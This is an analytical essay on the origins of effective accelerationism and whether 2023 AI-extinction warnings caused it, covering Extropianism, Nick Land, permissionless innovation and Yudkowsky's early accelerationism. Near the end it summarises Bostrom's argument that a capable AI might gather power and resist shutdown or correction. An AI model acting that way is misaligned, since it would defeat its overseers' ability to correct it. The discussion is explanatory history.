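# Effective accelerationism and AI safety alarm: which came first, and what that says about backlash

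## The claim, the movement and the dates

Effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") is a movement whose followers want technology, above all artificial intelligence (AI), to advance as fast as possible with little state control. A few friends posting under pseudonyms started it on Twitter at the end of May 2022. The best known, Beff Jezos, is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, whom Forbes identified in December 2023. The founders believe that markets and technology form one self-adjusting system, and that competition within it finds good uses for inventions more reliably than regulators can. The name comes partly from accelerationism, an older family of theories whose adherents want to intensify the forces of capitalism and technology rather than restrain them. Followers of e/acc call people who warn of AI catastrophe "doomers" and people who want slower development "decels". They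 object to making fear the main guide to innovation, but they do not reject all safety work. Nadia Asparouhova reports in *Tech Strikes Back*, her New Atlantis essay on the movement, that Jezos and his co-founder bayeslord have repeatedly endorsed efforts to align AI with human welfare.

AI safety is the research field and community concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, including human extinction. It was tiny for a long time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, co-founded by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, turned to these risks in 2005, and much of the discussion took place on LessWrong, a web forum of "rationalists", who try to make their thinking less biased. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good. Its members also give to causes such as global health, but many came to see AI as a threat to humanity's future, and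 EA became a main funder of AI safety. The name "effective accelerationism" parodies "effective altruism".

### A strong claim and a weak one

Between March and November 2023 scientists, company heads and campaigners warned in public that AI could cause catastrophe or extinction, and governments took notice. This was the 2023 alarm. During the same months e/acc went from a Twitter in-joke to a name that newspapers had to explain, so it is natural to suspect that the alarm had something to do with it. The suspicion comes in two strengths:

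- The strong claim: the 2023 alarm created the accelerationist movement.
- The weak claim: the 2023 alarm enlarged a movement that already existed.

A practical worry lies behind both. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous has to decide how loudly to say so, and if loud warnings produce organised opponents, that is a drawback of warning loudly. The backlash from an alarm is the opposition that would not have existed without it. An opponent who was already there counts only if the alarm made him louder, richer or better connected.

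Asparouhova comes close to the strong claim in one passage, where she describes the open letters of 2023 and then writes that accelerationists are reacting to the odd sight of technology leaders worrying about their own work. But she begins her essay with Jezos's announcement of May 2022, and she argues that e/acc pushes back against both AI safety and public distrust of the technology industry as a whole.

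The dates are evidence against the strong claim. Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, an entry in an online catalogue of internet jokes, includes screenshots of the earliest known tweets. A user called creatine_cycle wrote that he had "just invented a new philosophy with the boys", and another, zestular, replied with the name. The time stamp is 12:12 a.m. on 31 May 2022 (the exact day depends on the time zone). On the same date, zestular published a newsletter that defined the idea. This was almost ten months before the first of the big warnings of 2023.

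A defender of the strong claim can reasonably answer that a handful of people with a slogan is not yet a movement. In an unofficial transcript of a Twitter audio discussion, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), on the site diyhpl.us, bayeslord recalls early conversations with five or ten listeners, perhaps twenty, at three or four in the morning. But anyone who gives this answer has conceded that e/acc existed and is now arguing about its size, which is the weak claim. Dates can neither refute nor establish the weak claim, because it concerns how large e/acc would have become if nobody had raised the alarm.

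### Why "reacted or predated" is not one question

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) predates the 2023 alarm about AI, but Yudkowsky's institute had already been issuing warnings for some seventeen years when zestular used the name. The movement could therefore still be a backlash against those earlier warnings.

The founders' own words point that way. In the transcript Jezos says that the group bonded over "ripping on EAs and AI safety", and bayeslord mentions his unease at a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which he read as a case for global surveillance and world government. These are recollections, and founders like to tidy up their origins. But the transcript carries the date 3 March 2023, so nobody in the conversation could have been fitting the story to a pause letter that did not yet exist. A text from 2022 supports them too: Jezos and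 bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, already offered counter-arguments to "AGI alarmists". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that could match people across most intellectual work.)

Opposition that dates from 2022 cannot be blamed on the open letters of 2023, so it is not evidence that the letters were a tactical mistake. Whether warnings about AI provoke opposition in general is a broader question. The quieter warnings of the previous two decades also count there, and they could have provoked e/acc even though it began before the letters.

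Accelerationism may also have contributed to the alarm. Asparouhova quotes the musician Grimes, who told the founders in a Twitter discussion in March 2023 that they were "freaking people out" and driving some of them to "agitate for government regulation". This is one person's impression, without data to support it, but it doesn't fit an account in which alarm always comes before acceleration.

### Founding, growth and uptake

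The rise of e/acc had three stages, and evidence about one is of little use for understanding the others. Part of the confusion comes from treating them as a single event.

Founding means naming the movement, which dated posts and texts show was complete by the summer of 2022. Growth means gaining followers. Useful evidence of growth includes counts over time of likes, press mentions and accounts with "e/acc" in the display name, but testimony from people who joined about why they did is better. Uptake means influence on money and policy, and evidence of it may appear in investments, political donations, appointments and the wording of laws.

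The 2023 alarm came too late to play any part in the founding of e/acc, but it may have brought in followers. It may also have led people to use e/acc's slogans without adopting its beliefs. An investor with no interest in the founders' physics, for example, could have found the slogans useful once senators began to discuss licences for AI companies.

The stages also explain why observers disagree about when the movement arrived. In the transcript of 3 March 2023, bayeslord says the label had already gone viral because "latent beliefs were already there in a lot of people". In the same transcript, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls himself an "un-ironic accelerationist". Molly White, in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, says the phrase entered the mainstream only after OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed and reinstated its chief executive in November 2023. Both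 accounts can be right, because bayeslord was talking about a small part of Twitter and White about the general public.

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2022 | First known uses of "e/acc" on Twitter; zestular's newsletter | Founding |
| 10 July 2022 | Jezos and bayeslord publish the movement's principles | Founding |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Product launch |
| 22 March 2023 | Date on the open letter for a pause in AI training; wide press coverage follows a week later | Warning |
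| 29 March 2023 | *Time* publishes Yudkowsky's call to shut AI development down | Warning |
| 16 May 2023 | A US Senate subcommittee questions OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | Official attention |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety releases its statement on extinction | Warning |
| 6 June 2023 | Andreessen publishes "Why AI Will Save the World" | Accelerationist essay |
| 16 October 2023 | Andreessen publishes "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" | Accelerationist essay |
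| 1–2 November 2023 | The UK government hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park | Official attention |
| 17–22 November 2023 | OpenAI's board dismisses Altman, who then returns | Company crisis |

The pause letter is dated 22 March, but *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, from Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded, gives 29 March as the day he co-signed. Yudkowsky's response appeared in print that same day. The later date is safer for judging cause, because a tweet of 25 March is unlikely to be a reply to a letter that the press had not yet reported.

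### What the warnings of 2023 asked for

The warnings called for quite different things. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to one quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check compliance. The letter also asked for other measures, including new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. It said explicitly that it was not calling for a halt to AI development in general.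 The dangers it raised included loss of control over civilisation, propaganda and the automation of jobs.

Business Insider early on counted 1,125 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later reached 31,810. Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), signed, and so did Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI was building such systems.

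Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME he argued that if people held the field to the engineering standards of an ordinary road bridge, they would shut it down the next day. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, with no exemption for governments or armies, and wrote that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was the article's only author, and it is by far the most extreme of the prominent warnings, so it would be a mistake to attribute its demands to the others.

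Much of the first criticism of the pause letter came from people who did not want to speed up AI development. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who called the letter "dripping with AI hype" and said that the real dangers were the concentration of power and injustices that AI was already making worse. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objected that the drafters had passed over existing harms in favour of speculative ones. Timnit Gebru, who wrote a paper with Bender that the letter cites, complained that the drafters had used it to support nearly the opposite of its argument. She also found the accelerationists "absolutely bonkers", according to Asparouhova. These researchers belong to AI ethics, a field concerned mainly with present harms such as bias and surveillance. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024)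 points out that the tension between AI ethics and AI safety was already several years old, and that views on AI do not divide into two camps. Hostility to the letter is therefore a poor measure of support for e/acc.

Official attention came next, with a hearing on 16 May 2023 before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law (*Oversight of A.I.*, 2023). The witnesses were Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the pause letter (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). Altman supported licensing requirements for AI, as researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noted the next day (CNAS, 2023). Licensing is much milder than a moratorium, but it would be permanent, unlike a six-month pause. Some onlookers suspected the large laboratories of seeking rules that would suit them.

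The shortest of the warnings, and the one with the most powerful signatories, came two weeks later. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presents a single sentence in which the signatories call reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" and rank it with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement does not propose a pause, licensing or a regulator. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained in a preamble that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that they wanted to open up discussion. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Bengio, his fellow Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, then the three leading AI companies.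 IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) notes that Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and led AI research at Meta, did not sign.

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to keep studying the risks together but did not commit to any limits on development.

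## Pro-technology movements before 2022

Almost every position e/acc's founders took in 2022 already had defenders. Californian futurists had argued since the late 1980s for unlimited growth through free markets. Philosophers at an English university had described capitalism as a machine that keeps speeding itself up, and American libertarians had argued that inventors should not need permission. After 2016, people in the technology industry looked for ways to respond to a public that had turned against them. If e/acc grew out of these earlier ideas, it owes less to warnings about AI than the strong claim implies, because most of the older writers were arguing against other opponents.

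Resemblance does not prove that one movement came from another, though, because two groups of engineers who dislike regulators can arrive at the same arguments without reading each other. Showing influence requires more specific evidence, such as a citation, a borrowed term or a founder's account of what he had read.

### The Extropians

Extropianism was a libertarian branch of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Its main author was Max More, a philosopher who headed the Extropy Institute in California. Extropians wanted to increase "extropy", which More defined as a measure of qualities including intelligence, energy, vitality, opportunity and growth. The Lifeboat Foundation has reposted a version of his principles dated 7 August 1992. *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996) described them more fully under five headings: boundless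 expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order.

Spontaneous order is the closest of the five to e/acc. More used the phrase for order that nobody designs, as in markets, ecosystems and biological evolution. He preferred it to central planning because, he argued, prices convey more information than any person or organisation could gather, so no group of experts can understand an economy well enough to control it. The economist Friedrich Hayek had made the same argument against socialism decades earlier. More applied the idea to politics in general. He believed that society was evolving away from democracy, as it had from feudalism, towards a network of independent agents who coordinate through the market.

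He opposed people who wanted to limit growth or forbid experiments. He accused "apocalyptic environmentalism" of hallucinating catastrophe and making irresponsible doomsday predictions, and he told the Ottawa Citizen in 1995 that ecological activists exaggerated the danger for their own purposes. He proposed privatising the air as a remedy for damage to it. He also opposed states deciding for their citizens which experiments on their own bodies were safe.

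Much of this could pass for an e/acc post from 2023 if it were about AI instead of the environment. But More's text mentions AI only in a long list of technologies that would speed up change, and he was less reckless than his slogans suggest. He favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies". *Engines of Creation* (1986) was near the top of his reading list. In it, the engineer Eric Drexler promoted nanotechnology and also warned that it could destroy life on Earth.

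In later versions of the principles, More moved further from what e/acc would become. Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* lists the headings of the 2003 principles, in which "open society" and "self-direction" replace "spontaneous order". More's 1996 phrase "advancing without end" became "growing in healthy directions without bound" in Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*. Any influence the Extropians had on e/acc therefore came from their work in the 1990s.

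### The proactionary principle

More also wrote a rule for making decisions about new technology, which spread beyond his movement. He offered it as a replacement for the precautionary principle, which comes in several forms. The Wingspread Declaration of 1998, a strong form, calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The Rio Declaration of 1992 is weaker. It covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage, and it forbids governments to use uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

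In *The Proactionary Principle*, More reversed the burden of proof. He wrote the first version after a 2004 Extropy Institute summit whose keynote participants included the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He argued that because freedom to innovate is valuable, people who want a restriction must justify it. They must account for the restriction's own downsides, including the benefits it would prevent, and judge man-made risks by the same standard as natural ones. In his view, a restriction is worth considering only if the possible harm is both reasonably likely and severe, and it should be proportionate to that harm.

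More found six faults in the precautionary principle. He thought its users assume the worst case, neglect existing dangers, treat regulation as harmless and ignore a technology's possible benefits. He also thought it illegitimate to make innovators prove their innocence. Finally, he objected that the principle departs from common law, under which people are liable for the injuries they cause in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. He thought it works instead like an injunction that nobody had to obtain from a court. His examples came mostly from farming and chemistry, including the case of apple growers who lost the growth regulator Alar in 1989 after a public outcry he considered misinformed. These objections apply much more strongly to the Wingspread form than to the Rio form, which already includes cost as a consideration, but More held that every version was biased against progress.

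The revised text, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), is more procedural. Max More now called for disinterested experts, a devil's advocate, openness to everyone affected and a fixed point for reviewing each decision. These requirements make it much more cautious than a call to build everything as fast as possible.

Applied to AI, the principle gives no clear answer. More ranked irreversible harms above passing ones and risks to human life above risks to other species, which supports people who fear extinction. Their critics can cite his ranking of immediate and well-established threats above distant and uncertain ones. The outcome depends on how probable the catastrophe is, which e/acc followers and AI safety researchers disagree about.

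People who were not Extropians soon began discussing the principle. A 2007 post on Econlib, a libertarian-leaning economics site, recommended it over the "far more popular" precautionary principle. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, discussed it on his blog, The Technium, and credited the original to More, "the uber-extropian". *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013) weighed both principles as guides for public policy. By then, someone in the technology industry could easily have learned the argument without hearing of the Extropians, which makes it hard to trace who got it from whom.

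### Nick Land and the "technocapital singularity"

The Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU) was a group of staff and students at the University of Warwick in the 1990s who mixed French philosophy with cyberpunk fiction, cybernetics and dance music. They started from a passage in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972) by Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. Deleuze and Guattari observed that capitalism dissolves inherited customs and social roles, and asked whether the revolutionary course might be to push this process further instead of resisting it. They also held that capitalism keeps replacing the old restraints with new ones, a qualification that Nick Land, the leading figure in the CCRU, dropped.

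Land argued that commerce pays for industry, industry produces better machines, and the machines expand commerce, in a feedback loop that speeds up with each round. He thought nobody controlled the loop, and he saw no level at which it would settle down. In his 1994 essay "Meltdown", he called the runaway stage a "technocapital singularity". He wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", as he expected machine intelligence to outgrow its makers and did not expect them to benefit.

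Land therefore agreed with the most pessimistic AI safety researchers about where AI was heading, but welcomed it. The founders of e/acc kept Land's account of what drives technology forward but rejected most of his forecast of where it leads. The philosopher Émile Torres, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, quotes Verdon's estimate that an existential catastrophe from AGI has a "zero or near zero probability".

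Land's targets changed. In the 1990s he wrote against the academic left and against philosophers who put human beings at the centre. He later moved to Shanghai and joined the neoreactionaries, online writers who want to replace democracy with rule by a kind of chief executive. In *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) he described a "decelerator" attached to industrial capitalism and blamed the left for building it. The word is close to e/acc's insult "decel", but the coinage is obvious enough that the likeness may be accidental. Land also criticised AI safety directly, which was unusual at the time. In a 2013 blog post he attacked the idea, central to that field, that a superintelligent machine could have any goal.

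There is good evidence that effective accelerationism descends from Land's accelerationism. The futurist Giulio Prisco points out in *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (Turing Church, 2023) that a note to the founders' 2022 principles mentions Land's "original founding text for accelerationism". Land's ideas also had a plausible route from Warwick to San Francisco. Asparouhova describes in The New Atlantis how, after 2016, some people in technology blamed America's managerial class for their troubles and turned to Land and the neoreactionary blogger Mencius Moldbug.

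### Left, right and unconditional accelerationism

The literary theorist Benjamin Noys introduced the term "accelerationism" in its current sense in 2010 to criticise thinkers who hoped to get beyond capitalism by intensifying it, and some of them adopted the word. In a 2013 left-wing manifesto, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams argued that capitalism had begun to hold technology back. They wanted the left to take over capitalism's automation and planning systems instead of retreating into local protest.

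By the later 2010s, Twitter users were using abbreviations to distinguish kinds of accelerationism. "L/acc" stood for the left-wing programme and "r/acc" for Land's. "U/acc" stood for unconditional accelerationism, whose adherents thought that nobody could steer the process and nobody should try. When zestular replied with "e/acc" in May 2022, he was following a naming pattern that anyone familiar with accelerationist Twitter would have recognised.

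The form of its label is the only thing e/acc took from all three. Left accelerationists wanted to move beyond the market, which e/acc celebrates, and unconditional accelerationists have little reason to join a movement that urges its members to build. Their disputes were mostly with one another and with the rest of the left.

Xenogothic's *Nowhere Fast*, a history of the word "accelerationism" by a blogger sympathetic to its original use, helps explain how a school with anti-capitalist aims lent its name to a pro-capitalist one. According to the essay, accelerationism began in the late 2000s among bloggers who wanted to intensify the anti-capitalist feeling that capitalism itself produces, and it reached a wide audience only on 11 May 2017, when the *Guardian* published a long article by Andy Beckett. Beckett wrote that accelerationists want technology and capitalism "massively sped up and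 intensified", and that they often favour deregulation and much smaller government.

Anyone who learned the word from Beckett's definition had already learned something very near to e/acc, with the anti-capitalism gone. Asparouhova quotes the political scientist Samo Burja, who sighed at the announcement of May 2022 that accelerationism was "unfortunately now just a buzzword". (White supremacists had also taken up the term by then, for violence intended to bring about social collapse. That usage shares little with e/acc except the word.)

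### The case against asking permission

Virginia Postrel, then editor of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, published *The Future and Its Enemies* in 1998. She argued that left and right no longer marked the most important division in politics. She contrasted "dynamists", who accept an open-ended future that emerges from trial and error, with defenders of "stasis", who either long for a stable past or want experts to manage change. In this view, an environmentalist who wants a simpler way of life and a nationalist who fears foreign trade can be allies, and she wrote against both. Like More, she relied heavily on Hayek, arguing that useful knowledge is scattered among millions of people and that experiment is the way to discover it.

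Like Postrel, Jezos replaces the divide between left and right with one over technology and growth. According to Asparouhova, he says that the previous culture war was between left and right, but that now "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death". She also cites an informal Twitter poll in which e/acc followers split roughly evenly between left and right. The similarity doesn't show that Jezos had read Postrel. Andreessen at least knew of her, because "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" closes with a list of "patron saints" that includes both Postrel and Land.

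The policy side of the argument is clearest in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) by Adam Thierer, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market institute at George Mason University. Thierer opposed prior restraint, which he saw as making innovators get approval before they try something. He wanted experiments with new technologies and business models to be legal unless someone could make a compelling case that they would cause serious harm. He thought courts, competition and changing social habits could deal with most problems after they appeared. He reasoned that nobody can foresee all the uses of an invention, so a rule written in advance forbids good uses along with bad ones, and the public doesn't notice the benefits it has lost. His favourite example was the internet, which developers could build on without asking permission.

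Thierer was arguing with regulators and campaigners worried about issues such as online privacy, drones and driverless cars, where people can usually recover from a mistake and learn from it. His method is much harder to defend against someone who expects the first serious mistake with AI to be irreversible, with no courts left to award damages. His exception for serious harm leaves room for this objection, as does the proactionary principle, so the disagreement is again about how likely such harm is.

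His conclusions are closer to what e/acc wants from governments than anything Land wrote. But the evidence that e/acc borrowed from him is weaker than it is for Land, because the case against prior restraint was common among American libertarians by 2022, and a founder could have picked it up from dozens of places.

### The techlash and the replies to it

In the techlash, which began in about 2016, the press, the public and politicians turned against large technology firms. People had complained earlier, for instance about rising rents in San Francisco. Asparouhova dates the break to the autumn of 2016, when shocked legislators held technology companies partly to blame for Donald Trump's election and the industry was about to lose the friendly Obama administration. In the years that followed, she writes, people in technology suffered a "profound loss of identity" and split into factions.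 Some were remorseful and campaigned against the harms of social media, others took up San Francisco politics, and others set out to defend progress.

The defenders found a vocabulary in *Zero to One* (2014), in which the investor Peter Thiel distinguished definite optimists, who have a concrete plan for a better future and work on it, from indefinite optimists, who expect things to improve without knowing how. He placed most of Silicon Valley in the second group. In his view, founders were copying each other's methods and pitching variations on existing products ("Uber for trucking") when they should have been designing something they wanted to exist. The book appeared two years before the techlash, so Thiel cannot have meant it as a reply. He was criticizing complacency inside the industry, and his criticism became useful to the defenders once outsiders started asking what the disruption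 had been for.

Progress studies began with "We Need a New Science of Progress", a 2019 article in *The Atlantic* by the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Cowen had argued in *The Great Stagnation* (2011) that American growth had reached a plateau. The article proposed a discipline that would study how economic, scientific, technological and cultural advances have raised living standards, so that people could learn to produce more such advances. A community formed around the idea, along with a related "abundance" movement that wants to remove the institutional obstacles to housing, clean energy and scientific research. Both oppose stagnation, which in practice means slow permits and badly designed research grants, and they work on these problems through think tanks and civil servants rather than by attacking people on Twitter.

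Andreessen's "It's Time to Build" appeared in April 2020, when American hospitals were short of masks, tests and ventilators. He argued that the country had the money and knowledge to make them but lacked the will. He saw the same failure in housing, education, factories and transport, and he blamed inertia and established interests that use regulation to keep competitors out. AI catastrophe is not a theme of the essay, but it shows that Andreessen held these views almost three years before the pause letter. The alarm therefore cannot have caused his dislike of regulation and at most gave him a new occasion to express it.

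The founders link e/acc to the same period. Asparouhova says that Jezos and a handful of others began talking late at night on Twitter early in the Covid pandemic. Many worked for large technology companies and used pseudonyms so they could complain safely. Jezos left his employer after three years, moved back in with his parents, took out a loan and bought $100,000 worth of graphics processors for a company of his own. In March 2023, he recalled that engineers at such companies came to hate themselves because "the whole system tells them that they are bad", and that he had wanted "an ideology where the engineers and builders are heroes".

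That remark is a reply to the techlash and to bureaucracy at the firms the public was angry with. In another recollection from the same month, Jezos said the group had bonded over mocking EAs and AI safety, which is slightly at odds with the first. Both can be true of a long series of conversations, but he may also have emphasised whichever enemy suited his audience, so neither remark is enough to establish a single original motive.

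AI safety was an unlikely target for pro-technology movements in those years. Asparouhova compares the industry's support for it to a financier's patronage of the arts, saying that wealthy founders wished it well but did not engage with it very seriously.

### Shared ideas and documented descent

The links between these currents and e/acc differ a good deal in strength.

| Current | Main opponents | Link to e/acc |
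|---|---|---|
| Extropians, from the late 1980s | Environmentalists, state control | Close resemblance; name of Verdon's company, Extropic |
| Land and the CCRU, 1990s | Academic left, human-centred philosophy, later democracy | The founders' principles refer to him |
| L/acc, r/acc and u/acc, 2010s | One another, the rest of the left | Form of the label |
| Postrel (1998), Thierer (2014) | Regulators, planners, environmentalists | Andreessen lists Postrel as an inspiration |
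| Thiel (2014), progress studies (2019) | Complacency, stagnation | Shared readers and social circles |
| Andreessen (2020) | Inertia, protected incumbents | The same man later backed e/acc |

Torres makes the strongest claim for continuity, calling e/acc in many ways "an updated version of Extropianism centered around AGI". Part of the evidence is the name Extropic. The borrowing is hard to dispute, although the word might also appeal to a physicist because it sounds like the opposite of entropy. Torres also sees the proactionary principle in Andreessen's statement that any slowing of AI "will cost lives". The argument does have the same form as More's, but readers of Econlib and Thierer would have found it just as familiar.

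The founders of e/acc say it differs from transhumanism because it has no special loyalty to biological life. Torres replies that most transhumanists have none either. In a 1996 text, More looked forward to the "migration of personality from biological bodies into superior embodiments", which supports Torres on this point. The founders seem to have overestimated their originality. Still, it is odd to call them heirs to a tradition they consciously set themselves apart from, and a close match in doctrine does not show where they got theirs.

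Prisco's account has the same limitation. He joined the Extropians in the 1990s, still calls himself one, and writes that e/acc gives him "similar vibes". He recognises subjects from the old mailing lists in it, including nanotechnology, mind uploading and space settlement. His experience helps him judge the resemblance, but it gives him no special knowledge of what Verdon read. Prisco and Torres are also not independent sources, because Truthdig cites Prisco's article in support of Torres's case.

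Even if Torres is right, the result is of limited use for explaining e/acc. Torres puts effective altruism and AI safety in the same family as e/acc and calls their quarrel a "family dispute". Yudkowsky's own institute was founded to speed up the arrival of AI. If both sides descend from the Extropians, that descent cannot be why they fell out.

In *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, Noys (2025) treats e/acc as proof that right-wing accelerationism has survived while the left-wing kind has faded. He writes that e/acc borrows from Land and from science fiction. Yet he describes accelerationism as a movement to embrace technology and abstract thought and "punch through to a postcapitalist future", which nobody in e/acc wants. He also notes that the corporation as a living, thinking being was a nightmare in William Gibson's cyberpunk novels and has since become a promise.

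Xenogothic gives better grounds for seeing a break. It describes the accelerationism of the late 2000s as less a continuation of 1990s theory than a response to that theory's failure, which the 2008 financial crash made plain. On this reading, Land was somewhat separate from the movement that later claimed him. The founders of e/acc, who refer to Land directly, would then have bypassed the accelerationists of the 2010s and taken little from them but the suffix "/acc".

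In Citation Needed, Molly White calls both e/acc and effective altruism a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's "same old impulses". If she is right, e/acc's ancestors matter less, because investors and founders would have resisted AI regulation anyway and found another slogan. Andreessen's 2020 essay fits her view well, but the engineers who talked on Twitter at three in the morning fit it less well, since most were employees with little to gain from a change in the law.

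From their first summer, the founders of e/acc argued against effective altruists and AI safety researchers, which was possible only because those people had already been warning about AI for years. Postrel, More, Thierer, Cowen and Collison had argued against environmentalists, regulators and slow institutions, so older books don't explain e/acc's choice of opponents, and neither does commercial interest.

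## Warnings about AI before ChatGPT, and their early critics

The founders of e/acc could react only to warnings that had reached them by the end of May 2022. Between 2014 and 2017, famous people warned a very large audience that AI might destroy humanity, and several prominent critics said they were wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky had started out wanting superhuman AI as fast as possible, but from late 2021 he told a much smaller audience that AI would probably destroy humanity and that he had more or less run out of ideas for preventing it.

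### Yudkowsky's accelerationist years

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a 1998 post to the Extropians' mailing list, Yudkowsky recalled reading a library copy of Vernor Vinge's *True Names* and finding a passage about history reaching "a kind of singularity", past which the old ways of predicting the future stop working. He decided on the spot that Vinge was right and that this would be his life's work. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, an earlier message to the same list, announced the resulting essay, "Staring Into The Singularity", which gave readers an interim meaning of life: "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023), which rejects most of what he has believed since, calls Yudkowsky's essay "ultra-accelerationist".

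A few years later, in *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed building a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself. Each redesign would make it better at the next one, until it passed human ability. He wanted this done by 2010, preferably by 2005. Volunteers would write the core software in the open, an industry would grow up around it by making programming cheaper, and a new non-profit, the Singularity Institute, would pay for the last stage.

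Yudkowsky wanted to hurry because he already feared extinction. He thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out the human race, and he wanted a superhuman AI in place before anyone could use nanotechnology to fight a war. The founders of e/acc, by contrast, want speed because they think the danger is negligible.

The plan also dealt with backlash against the project itself. Yudkowsky wrote that no group yet opposed it directly and that its supporters should try to keep it that way. Ideally, politicians would leave them alone and "citadels of technophobia" would be worrying about something else. If governments did try to regulate AI, supporters should fight the rules or evade them, if necessary by moving to Australia or China. He considered toning down the message to avoid panicking people. He decided that this might make sense for introductory material but was pointless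 for the rest, because opponents would accuse the project of plotting the end of humanity whatever its supporters said.

Yudkowsky had wanted to set off runaway self-improvement in AI, but in about 2003, according to Palladium, he concluded that it would probably end in extinction. The Singularity Institute, which had opened in 2000 and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), changed direction too. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave the institute's aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", the runaway self-improvement that the mathematician I. J. Good had described in 1965.

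He still wanted to build the machine, but he now proposed a "Friendly AI" that would share human values. According to Palladium, it would essentially take over the world, both to stop anyone else's unfriendly AI and to deliver a utopia. Nick Bostrom calls a single power of this kind a "singleton". Anyone who had absorbed Hayek's or More's distrust of central control could object to that plan without having any view about how dangerous AI was. This bears on whether alarm caused the backlash, because it gave libertarians a reason to oppose AI safety that did not depend on who was raising the alarm or how loudly.

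Few people were listening in those years, when AI safety was what Asparouhova, in The New Atlantis, calls a "cottage research field". In 2006 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson started a blog, Overcoming Bias, from which LessWrong later grew, and Hanson became one of Yudkowsky's first serious critics. In Yudkowsky's later account of their debate, Hanson expected AI to need separate training for many particular tasks, while Yudkowsky expected ability to carry over between tasks. Outsiders were less patient. In Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the interviewer compares him to a geneticist who believes in the resurrection, as a clever man with preposterous beliefs. The same interviewer had talked to him on a web show in 2008 and had wrongly assumed he was a follower of Ray Kurzweil.

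### The public wave of 2014 to 2017

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to readers outside LessWrong. He reasoned that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable machine might pursue almost any aim, even a trivial one. Gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would help it achieve most aims. A machine that improved itself quickly might therefore gather power and resist its makers before they could correct a mistake in the goal they gave it. Bostrom did not claim that this was close, and much of the book is about how to prevent it.

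The book's reception owed a lot to Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. Musk recommended it on Twitter in August 2014 and suggested that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he compared building AI to summoning a demon, and in December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for safety research early in 2015, and at the end of that year he, Altman and others announced OpenAI, a non-profit that was supposed to develop AI for everyone's benefit. One of the most concrete results of the warnings was therefore a new AI laboratory. The reasoning behind it was similar to that of *The Plan to Singularity*, which was that if somebody is going to build the technology, it is better to build it yourself.

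Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-remembered reply in 2015, when he compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that the problem, if it ever arose, was too remote for anyone to do useful work on.

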